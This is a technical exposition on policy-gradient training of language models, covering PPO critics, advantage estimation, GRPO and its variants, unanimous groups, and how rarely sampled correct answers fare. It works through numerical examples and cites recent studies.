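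If the reward $R$ arrives only at the end of a response, the simplest advantage for token $t$ is $R - V(s_t)$. PPO generally uses a more flexible formula, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. Let $\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ be the change in the critic's prediction when the model adds token $t$. For the last token, $R$ takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$. The advantage is then

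$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. (The full formula also has a discount factor for delayed rewards, which developers of language models commonly set to 1.)

Suppose the critic predicts 0.31 before the first token of a three-token response, 0.50 after the first token and 0.20 after the second, and the response turns out to be wrong.

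| Token | Prediction before it | Change $\delta$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | +0.19 | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| Second | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Third | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the reward minus the critic's value. The policy gradient is then correct on average even if the critic is poor, but individual updates are noisy. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise but relies more on the critic, whose errors bias the update. A smaller $\lambda$ can also give a token in a failed response a positive advantage, as with the first token here.

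PPO applies the critic only to prefixes that occurred in the samples. The critic could also evaluate the prefix that an unsampled token would have produced, but PPO does not do this.

### How accurate critics are

Critics for language models have often been poor. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the true success probability at 19 points in each of 64 responses by generating 128 to 256 new continuations from each point. The success probability often rose or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat. Such a critic can distinguish promising responses from unpromising ones, but it can't identify the step at which a response went wrong.

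They trace the problem partly to the way PPO trains the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, every position in a response has the same target, the response's final reward. The average squared error over the response is then the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions, so training penalises a critic for changing its prediction midway. Training the critic at only three or four well-spaced positions per response reduced this flattening. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was smaller, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

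A critic is also unreliable early in training. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and found that the critic was less accurate than a constant baseline for about the first 150 steps. Replacing the critic with the average reward early on made learning faster and steadier. Over a full run, ordinary PPO still beat GRPO on Sokoban (31% success against 16%) and on two other tasks that required a series of actions. On competition mathematics the two were nearly equal, at 37% and 38%.

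Several groups have tried to make critics more accurate or reduce the compute they need. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that critics that generate text before giving an estimate make smaller errors than ordinary ones. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter critics guided a 14-billion-parameter policy better than a single full-sized critic did. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) combines a limit on probability changes with several fixes to the critic. With one sampled response per prompt, it matched or beat a group-based method that sampled 16. The weaknesses of earlier critics therefore seem to come largely from how developers trained them.

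### When every sample fails

Suppose PPO draws four samples from the four-answer policy and all of them are A, which happens about 13% of the time. If the critic predicts 0.31, each sample has an advantage of −0.31. The first step is then the same as the REINFORCE step after one draw of A. A's probability falls by 0.48 percentage points, and most of that goes to B because B is the most likely alternative.

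B would gain just as much if it were wrong, provided the critic's prediction were the same. When every sample succeeds instead, the advantages are positive as long as the critic predicts less than 1, and the update makes the sampled answers more likely.

The penalties are justified if the critic's prediction is accurate. If the policy does succeed 31% of the time on this prompt, the batch was unlucky, and over many batches the penalties and rewards average to the correct gradient. If the policy almost never succeeds on this prompt, the prediction of 0.31 is too high, perhaps carried over from easier prompts. The penalties still move probability away from the sampled answers, which could eventually help the policy find a correct one, but most of that probability goes to the next most likely answers.

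Many critics can output any number, including values below the lowest possible reward. If the lowest reward is 0 and the critic predicts −0.05, a wrong response that earns 0 has an advantage of +0.05, so PPO makes it more likely. Qi, Zhou and Lee prevent this by restricting the critic's output to the range of possible rewards.

The other choice is to subtract the average advantage of the whole batch and divide by the standard deviation. Qi, Zhou and Lee warn that the subtraction can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose a batch has one response to each of two prompts, both responses fail, and the critic predicted 0.1 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second. The raw advantages are −0.1 and −0.3. After normalisation they are +1 and −1, so PPO reinforces the failed response to the prompt with the lower prediction.

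Without these complications, PPO penalizes each repeated failure less than the last, because every failed response also trains the critic to predict a lower reward for that prompt. If the model keeps failing until the critic predicts 0, every failed response has an advantage of zero and the reward no longer changes the policy.

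## GRPO: why a group that agrees gives no update

A critic is usually a second network about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dropped the critic for this reason. Instead, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline.

In the simplest setting, this baseline keeps the logits of unsampled answers from moving. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the rewards contribute nothing to the update, even when all the answers are correct.

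### The group-relative advantage

Let $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ be the rewards of the $G$ responses in a group. GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\mathrm{Adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, which then enters PPO's clipped objective.

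Suppose the four-answer policy produces the group A, A, B, A. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, their average is 0.25, and $\sigma$ is 0.433. Each A has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.577, and B has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.732. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ inside the square root, which gives −0.5 and +1.5.)

The four advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group. The rewards' deviations from the group average cancel out, and dividing them all by $\sigma$ does not change that.

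### Fixed logits, moving probabilities

On the first step after sampling, GRPO averages the REINFORCE update over the group. For independent logits, the change in the logit of any answer $c$ is

$$\Delta z_c = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,a_i = c}\mathrm{Adv}_i \;-\; \eta\,\pi(c)\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \mathrm{Adv}_i$$

REINFORCE moves the logits of unsampled answers through the second term. In GRPO this term is zero because the advantages sum to zero. The change in an answer's logit then depends only on the advantages of its own samples, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) derives for the same setting. In the example, A's logit falls by $0.433\,\eta$ and B's rises by the same amount. C and D have no samples, so their logits do not change.

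Their probabilities still change, because the softmax divides by a sum that includes A and B. The table shows the result for a step size of 0.1. The last column shows what would have happened if the checker had marked A correct and B wrong.

| Answer | Before | After, with B correct | After, with A correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58.16% | 61.80% |
| B | 30% | 31.71% | 28.34% |
| C | 9% | 9.111% | 8.877% |
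| D | 1% | 1.012% | 0.986% |

When B is correct, the probabilities of C and D both grow by a factor of 1.012. A has twice B's probability, so the equal and opposite logit changes take more from A than they give to B, and C and D share the difference. When A is correct, the same arithmetic multiplies both probabilities by 0.986. The common factor follows from

$$\Delta \log \pi(c) \approx -\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_i \mathrm{Adv}_i\,\pi(a_i) \qquad \text{for every unsampled } c$$

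With right-or-wrong rewards, unsampled answers lose probability if the correct samples were, on average, more likely than the incorrect ones, and gain probability if the correct samples were less likely. *GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for a related update. To first order, the log-probability of every answer without its own advantage changes by the same amount, regardless of the answer's quality.

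### How exact the zero sum is

In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a group's advantages don't sum to zero. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in three ways: with ordinary GRPO, with the positive advantages multiplied by 10, and with the positive advantages divided by 10. Dividing the positive advantages makes the sum negative, so the logits of unsampled answers rise in proportion to their probabilities, as they do in REINFORCE after a penalty.

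Even so, the model trained with the smaller positive advantages did better than ordinary GRPO on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. With 256 samples per problem, it did about as well as the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained model on two of three benchmarks. However, the smaller advantages sometimes made training unstable. Multiplying the positive advantages by 10 made entropy fall fastest and hurt pass@k at large $k$. The experiment does not isolate the effect on unsampled answers, because it also changes how strongly training reinforces correct answers.

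The zero sum holds exactly if each whole response is one action with its own logit. At the token level, it holds only in a context that all the responses share. They all share the prompt, so their advantages can cancel at the first token. After the responses diverge, a context may occur only in correct responses. All the advantages there are positive, so the logits of unsampled tokens fall, as they do in REINFORCE after a reward.

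With the original GRPO objective, the weights may not sum to zero even at the first token, because the objective divides each response's contribution by its length. If B has 100 tokens and each A has 200, B's weight at the first token is 1.732/100 and the three As have a combined weight of −1.732/200. The sum is positive, so the logits of unsampled first tokens fall.

### When every response earns the same reward

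If the policy produces A, A, A, A, all four rewards are 0 and so is their average. Every deviation from the average is 0, and so is $\sigma$, so the advantage is 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula is undefined here and sets the advantages to zero, as is standard. Other programs add a small constant to $\sigma$, which also gives zero because the numerator is zero. The reward-driven part of the update is therefore zero, and none of the four logits or probabilities changes.

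Now suppose the policy produces B, B, D, B. All four rewards are 1, so their average is 1 and the advantages are again zero. D's probability does not change, even though the model sampled it and the checker marked it correct. GRPO makes a sampled, rewarded action more likely only if some other response in its group earns a lower reward.

REINFORCE without a baseline would have raised D's logit in that group. PPO can also learn from a unanimous group because its critic's prediction comes from outside the group, while GRPO compares rewards only within the group.

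Any method that scores responses only by their differences from others in the group gives zero advantages when the rewards are equal, whether or not it divides by $\sigma$. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), for example, replaces the whole formula. It turns the rewards into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each weight by the group size and subtracts 1. Equal rewards give equal weights, so these advantages are zero too.

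### The standard-deviation identity

Between the unanimous cases, the strength of the update depends on how evenly the group divides. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, with $k$ neither 0 nor $G$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average score of the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ that of the incorrect ones, where a response's score is the gradient of its log-probability. The GRPO update for the prompt, before multiplying by the step size, is

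$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

The proof takes a few lines. The average reward is $k/G$, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

A correct response has the advantage $(1-k/G)/\sigma = (G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and an incorrect one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. The scores of the correct responses add up to $k\,\bar s_+$ and those of the incorrect ones to $(G-k)\,\bar s_-$. The average of advantage times score over the group is therefore

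$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,k\,\bar s_+ - \frac{k}{G\sigma}\,(G-k)\,\bar s_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

Since $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$, the factor in front equals $\sigma$, which completes the proof.

For the group A, A, B, A, the factor is $\sqrt{3}/4 = 0.433$. With entries in the order A, B, C, D, the score of B is (−0.60, +0.70, −0.09, −0.01) and the score of A is (+0.40, −0.30, −0.09, −0.01). Subtracting the score of A from the score of B gives (−1, +1, 0, 0). The entries for C and D cancel because they are the same in both scores, and the update is the one calculated above.

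The identity applies to any model, including a neural network with shared parameters. But in such a network, the two average scores can have different effects on an unsampled answer's logit, so an update along their difference can change that logit.

The next table gives the advantages and the factor for groups of eight. The last column is for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by $\sigma$.

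| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | GRPO factor | Dr. GRPO factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |

A single correct response among eight has a large advantage, but the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales the group's update, is smaller than for an even split. Bay and Yearick describe this standard deviation as the size of the update. That is exact only if the difference between the average score vectors of correct and incorrect responses has the same length for every prompt, which is not generally true of a language model.

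### Dr. GRPO and the leave-one-out baseline

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It removes GRPO's division by $\sigma$ and by response length, leaving only the reward minus the group average.

GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses substantially shorter.

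Dividing by $\sigma$ gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always solves or almost never solves. In the table, the factor for a group with one correct response is 66% of the factor for an even split under GRPO, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick explain that, for very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success probability $p$. A small improvement on a prompt with a 5% success rate then counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. This could help with hard problems, but it also gives more of the update to nearly solved ones.

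Dr. GRPO's advantage is almost the same as that of an older method, the leave-one-out baseline, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models. For each response, the baseline $b_i$ is the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses. The rewards of the whole group sum to $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, which gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

In the group A, A, B, A, the leave-one-out advantage is 1 for B and −1/3 for each A. Subtracting the group average instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of those values, so a step size one third larger makes its update identical to the leave-one-out update. The leave-one-out advantages therefore also sum to zero, and a unanimous group gives no update under either method.

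Lambert notes that the leave-one-out estimate of the gradient is exactly unbiased because $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$. Unanimous groups give no update, but the larger updates from mixed groups make up for this. In the four-answer example, the exact slope for D's logit is 0.0069. Only 3.9% of groups of four contain D, and D's logit does not move in the others. The average over all groups is still 0.0069, so the average over the groups that contain D must be about 0.175.

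*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, among mixed groups alone, correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average. For example, if a prompt has a 5% success rate and is sampled in groups of eight, about a third of the groups are mixed. Each of these contains at least one success, so their average success rate is about 15%. The baseline in these groups is therefore about three times the true success rate. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes the scale of the advantages but does not remove the bias.

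### How often groups agree

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the responses are independent samples, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. A group cannot be both, so

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so the table covers easy prompts as well as hard ones.

| Success probability | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
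|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | <0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

Larger groups help greatly when $p$ is 10% but very little when it is 0.1%. If $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, every group is unanimous, whatever its size.

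The overall rate therefore depends on how difficulty varies across the training set. Bay and Yearick calculated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's solve rate on each problem over 64 attempts. With these rates as success probabilities, 59% of groups would be unanimous at $G = 4$, 44% at $G = 8$, 32% at $G = 16$ and 17% at $G = 64$. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so under the recorded rates these 11.2% would produce unanimous groups at any size.

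The formula overstates how often groups are unanimous, particularly large ones, because the recorded rates are only estimates. When Bay and Yearick drew groups directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were unanimous at $G = 8$ and 30% at $G = 16$. Treating all 64 attempts at each problem as one group, only 11.2% were unanimous, compared with the formula's 17%. Even some of that 11.2% could give mixed results in a larger group, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% yields no success in 64 attempts about half the time.

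Small groups also weaken the average update on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick compared the average GRPO update with its value for very large groups. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, the average update with groups of eight is 54% of that value. Reaching 95% takes groups of 69, compared with groups of 11 for a prompt with a 50% success rate. These figures are for GRPO with its division by $\sigma$; the average leave-one-out update is the same at every group size.

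They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, with groups of eight and starting difficulties from Big-Math. The simulation used no language model. Each prompt had a single adjustable number that set its probability of success, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. The share of unanimous groups closely followed the formula, as expected, because the simulation drew independent right-or-wrong results and the formula assumes the same. That share rose towards 100% as the prompts were solved. Among the hardest quarter of prompts at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. This difference depends on using the same step size for both methods, even though Dr. GRPO's updates are smaller.

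Unanimous groups are also common in real training. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained 3- and 4-billion-parameter models to call external software tools. In both runs, only about 20% of the prompts produced groups with any difference in reward. They had already filtered both datasets, and for one had removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model.

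### Graded rewards, KL penalties and later steps

The identity and the unanimity formula both assume rewards of 0 and 1. With graded rewards, two wrong responses can get different rewards, so a group with no correct answer can still produce an update. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, which rarely gives several different responses the same reward. In *SCOPE-RL*, a verifier gives partial credit for correct answers to a chain of easier sub-questions, so responses that all miss the final answer can still get different rewards.

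The update then depends on whatever the reward differences measure. Suppose the group is A, A, C, A, and only C earns 0.1 for putting its answer in the required format, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale, so C's advantage is +1.732, the same as B's for being correct. Without the division, C's advantage would be 0.075 and B's 0.75. Because GRPO standardises rewards, a group that agrees on correctness can produce a full-sized update from a small difference in format.

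A KL penalty makes unanimous groups produce an update without any difference in reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath*, the coefficient of a sampled token's score, on the first step after sampling, is

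$$\mathrm{Adv} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and the two probabilities are those of the token under the reference model and the current policy. If the advantage is zero, the second part remains. Suppose the group is A, A, A, A, the reference model gave A a probability of 0.75, and the current policy gives it 0.60. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the coefficient is 0.04 × 0.25 = +0.01. The update makes A slightly more likely although the checker has just marked it wrong four times.

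Many developers now switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models, according to Lambert. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker makes the penalty unnecessary. A learned reward model can become inaccurate as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on, but a program that compares final answers avoids this problem.

After the first step on a batch, PPO's probability ratios are no longer all 1, so the weighted advantages in a mixed group no longer sum to zero. B's ratio is 1.057 and A's is 0.969, which makes the sum slightly positive and lowers the logits of C and D, C's by about 0.0003 on the second step. If clipping later removes B's gradient, only the penalties on A remain, so the sum becomes negative and the logits of C and D rise. The ratios don't affect a unanimous group, because its advantages are all zero. *DeepSeekMath*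 used only one update per batch, so the first-step analysis covers it.

### All wrong and all right

GRPO makes no update when all eight responses in a group fail or when all eight succeed, but developers can learn very different things about the prompt from the two results.

If all eight responses are correct, the model probably already solves the problem reliably. In the tool-calling runs, a prompt whose responses were all correct in one pass through the data usually had all-correct responses in the next. The probability of this was above 80% in one run and above 90% in the other for most of training. The model has little accuracy left to gain on such a prompt, although its responses may still differ in ways that a reward for the final answer does not measure.

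When all eight answers fail, the policy may still have a lot of room to improve. The four-answer policy, which succeeds 31% of the time, fails all eight times in about 5% of groups, and a policy that succeeds 5% of the time does so in 66% of groups. But the prompt might also be far beyond the model, or its reference answer might be wrong, and then more samples would be wasted. The rewards in a single group cannot distinguish these cases, and GRPO leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged in all of them.

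## How long a rare action waits, and what happens to it meanwhile

When all eight responses in a group fail, the group may have been too small to include a correct one. If the policy takes an action with probability $p$, the chance that the action appears in none of $N$ independent samples is $(1-p)^N$, and it takes $1/p$ draws on average to appear for the first time. D has a probability of 1%, so it takes 100 draws on average, or six or seven groups of 16.

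The average wait for a one-in-a-million action depends on where the action can occur. If it is a particular response to a particular prompt, the training program has to visit that prompt about 62,500 times, with 16 samples per visit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run went through its questions only 1.6 times. But an action such as checking an answer by a second method could appear on any prompt, so every sample is a chance to produce it. With batches of 8,192 responses, the average wait is then about 122 batches, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training responses would contain about five examples.

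Individual waits vary widely, with 37% longer than average and 5% more than three times the average. These figures assume that $p$ stays fixed, but training keeps changing the policy before the action first appears.

### Updates that miss the rare answer

A group can be mixed, and so produce an update, without containing D. *F-GRPO* gives a formula for how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the total probability of all correct answers and $\tau$ the probability of the rare correct one. The group misses the rare answer with probability $(1-\tau)^N$. This includes two kinds of unanimous group: those with only other correct answers, which have probability $(\mu-\tau)^N$, and those with only wrong answers, which have probability $(1-\mu)^N$. Subtracting both gives

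$$P(\text{mixed, but without the rare answer}) = (1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

For D, $\tau$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.31.

| Group size | No D in the group | Unanimous, no D | Mixed, no D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.72 | <0.01 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.08 | <0.01 | 0.08 |

The probability peaks at 0.88 for groups of ten. Smaller groups are often unanimous, and much larger ones usually contain D.

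GRPO's first step on such a group changes D's probability only through the softmax function. While A is more common than B, D's probability rises a little, as it did after the group A, A, B, A. Once B is the most common answer, every mixed group without D lowers D's probability. Suppose B has reached 60% and A has fallen to 30%, and the model samples three Bs and one A. With a step size of 0.1, the total probability of a correct answer rises from 61% to 62.8%, while D's probability falls from 1% to 0.986%.

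### D declines even with full information

Missed samples are not the only reason that D declines. Suppose the algorithm knew every reward and followed the exact gradient in very small steps. B's logit would rise at the rate $\pi(B)(1-J)$ and D's at the rate $\pi(D)(1-J)$, where $J$ is the expected reward. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{dz_B}{dz_D} = \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(D)} = e^{z_B - z_D}$$

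Therefore, $e^{-z_D} - e^{-z_B}$ stays at its initial value of 1 − 0.033 = 0.967. Since $e^{-z_B}$ is always positive, $e^{-z_D}$ must stay above 0.967, so D's logit, which starts at 0, can never exceed 0.034, while B's logit has no upper limit.

| Success probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 1.00% |
| 46% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 8.9% | 1.05% |
| 78% | 16.9% | 76.8% | 5.5% | 0.79% |
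| 91% | 6.0% | 90.8% | 2.7% | 0.47% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.12% |

D gains slightly until B overtakes A, then declines, even though D was never missing from a sample. When two actions have the same average reward, the more common one increases its lead, a tendency Mei and colleagues call "self-reinforcing."

GRPO follows the same path on average if its steps are small. By the standard-deviation identity, a mixed group's update is proportional to the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect responses. The expected difference is the same for every mixed group and points along the exact gradient. For a single prompt with independent logits, group size therefore affects the speed and noise of training but not its average direction.

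### Two studies of group size

*BroRL* analyses how one update changes the total probability of correct actions, $Q$. Let $R_c$ and $R_w$ be the rewards for correct and wrong actions, with $R_c \ge 0 \ge R_w$. Let $S$ be the sum of reward times probability over the distinct actions in the sample. The sums of squared probabilities are $A_2$ for sampled correct actions, $B_2$ for sampled wrong ones, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ for unsampled correct and wrong ones. The paper's mass-balance theorem is

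$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S)(1-Q)A_2 + (S-R_w)\,Q B_2 + S\big(Q U_- - (1-Q)U_+\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms come from sampled actions and are never negative, but the third comes from unsampled actions and can be. This happens, for example, when the sampled rewards are mostly positive and the unsampled probability is concentrated on correct actions. An action with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled sums on average, so the third term shrinks as $N$ grows. *BroRL* therefore recommends very large groups.

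Both *BroRL* and *F-GRPO* derive their results from the update

$$\Delta z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,p_i\,(R_i - S)$$

with $R_i = 0$ for unsampled actions. This update has a factor $p_i$ that REINFORCE and GRPO do not apply to a sampled action, because the two papers differentiate its probability instead of its log-probability. Common actions already appear more often in the samples, so the extra factor counts their probability twice. If the model samples only D and earns a reward of 1, this rule raises D's logit by $0.0099\,\eta$. REINFORCE without a baseline raises it by $0.99\,\eta$, a hundred times as much.

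The miss formula does not depend on the update rule, so it applies to GRPO unchanged. *F-GRPO* also proves that unsampled correct actions can lose probability while correct actions as a whole gain it. The example with three Bs showed that this can happen under GRPO too, although there the unsampled actions lose probability only through the softmax function. Under the papers' rule, their logits can fall as well.

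*BroRL*'s warning about the third term does not carry over. In GRPO's first step with independent logits, the change in total correct probability is approximately

$$\Delta Q \approx \frac{\eta}{G}\Big[(1-Q)\sum_{\text{correct } i}\pi(a_i)\,\mathrm{Adv}_i \;+\; Q\sum_{\text{wrong } i}\pi(a_i)\,|\mathrm{Adv}_i|\Big]$$

Both sums are positive in a mixed group, and unsampled actions contribute nothing. So even a mixed group of two raises the total probability of a correct answer if the step is small.

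### What the simulations and training runs found

*BroRL* tested its theory on a simulated policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. With small groups, some correct actions lost probability over 1,000 steps. With the largest groups, of 51,200 samples, every correct action gained probability. That result may not hold in general, since D loses probability even with full information. The simulation favoured rare correct actions in two ways. Nearly all the correct actions started out equally likely, so none could dominate as B does. It also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which can let a rare action's logit rise about as fast as a common one's.

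*F-GRPO* used a similar simulation but measured what share of the correct actions' initial probability belonged to those whose probability had not since fallen. This share stayed high with very small and very large groups but fell sharply with groups of intermediate size. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size.

Its experiments on a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B, show a similar pattern. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

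| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

*F-GRPO* also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that the untrained model rarely produced. These solutions became less likely at every group size, with the largest decline in groups of eight and the smallest in groups of two. The miss formula may explain part of this pattern, but the average GRPO step does not predict it for a single prompt. Noise, shared parameters and the relative weight of different prompts could all contribute.

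*F-GRPO* proposes multiplying a group's advantages by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, where $k$ is the number of correct responses, $G$ is the group size and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. A group of eight with seven correct responses keeps 35% of its usual update, while one with a single correct response keeps 94%. This raised pass@256 on the mathematics benchmarks from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. Much of that gain came from smaller updates, since lowering the learning rate to match the average reduction gave 69.2%. On three other benchmarks, however, the lower learning rate raised pass@256 only from 55.9% to 57.9%, while the new method raised it to 63.3%.

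*BroRL* continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 reinforcement-learning steps. With groups of 16, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 after 134 hours. With groups of 512, it reached 62.9 after 123 hours and 63.0 after 174. Across more than 10,000 problem instances, the larger groups scored 0.33 percentage points higher in pass@1 at roughly equal compute, which is a small but statistically significant difference. The larger groups also nearly doubled generation speed, so the gain may come as much from more samples per hour as from fewer missed answers. *BroRL* tested only these two group sizes on language models and reported pass@1, which does not measure whether rare correct answers survived.

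### Does sampling eventually find the best action?

With enough time, a policy might find the best action however rare it is at first. This depends on how fast the action's probability falls while it waits. If $p_t$ is its probability at draw $t$, the chance that the model never samples it is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

If $p_t$ shrinks like $1/t$, this product is zero and the model is certain to sample the action eventually. If it shrinks like $1/t^2$, the probabilities have a finite sum, and the model may never sample the action.

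Mei and colleagues' convergence proof for REINFORCE relies on this distinction. The factor $1-\pi(a)$ in the softmax update slows the growth of an action's probability as it nears 1, which keeps the probabilities of the other actions from falling faster than $1/t$. For ten actions with rewards between −1 and 1 and a smallest gap of 0.1, their theorem requires a step size of about 0.000008. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence for any constant step size. Both proofs exclude ties in average reward, so neither covers B and D. Even a proof that allowed ties would show only that the policy ends up giving correct answers, which it could do by giving B alone.

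Natural policy gradient, which divides the sampled action's update by its probability, lacks this slowing effect. Chung and colleagues prove that it can settle on the wrong action forever. The proof covers their two-action problem, with rewards of 1 and 0, for any baseline $b$ below zero. Let $\theta_0 \le 0$ be the initial logit of the better action minus that of the worse one, and $\alpha$ the step size. The chance that the model never samples the better action is at least

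$$(1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

For $\theta_0 = -2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $b = -1$, the better action starts with a probability of 12%, and at least 23% of runs never try it. Lower variance does not guarantee that the policy finds the best action, since even the variance-minimising baseline can lead it to the second-best action in a three-action problem.

One remedy for rarely sampled actions is to draw samples from a separate distribution that gives every action a large enough probability. This works when there are only a handful of actions, but a language model has so many possible responses that most would still be extremely rare under any distribution.

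Learning can also be slow without any sampling. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the algorithm exact gradients on a chain of situations, each with at most three actions that started out equally likely. In this chain, the time to learn a situation grows at least roughly as the 1.5th power of the time to learn the one two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if an early situation takes 1,000 steps, the situations two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown when it has exact gradients, but it can settle on a wrong action when it has to sample.

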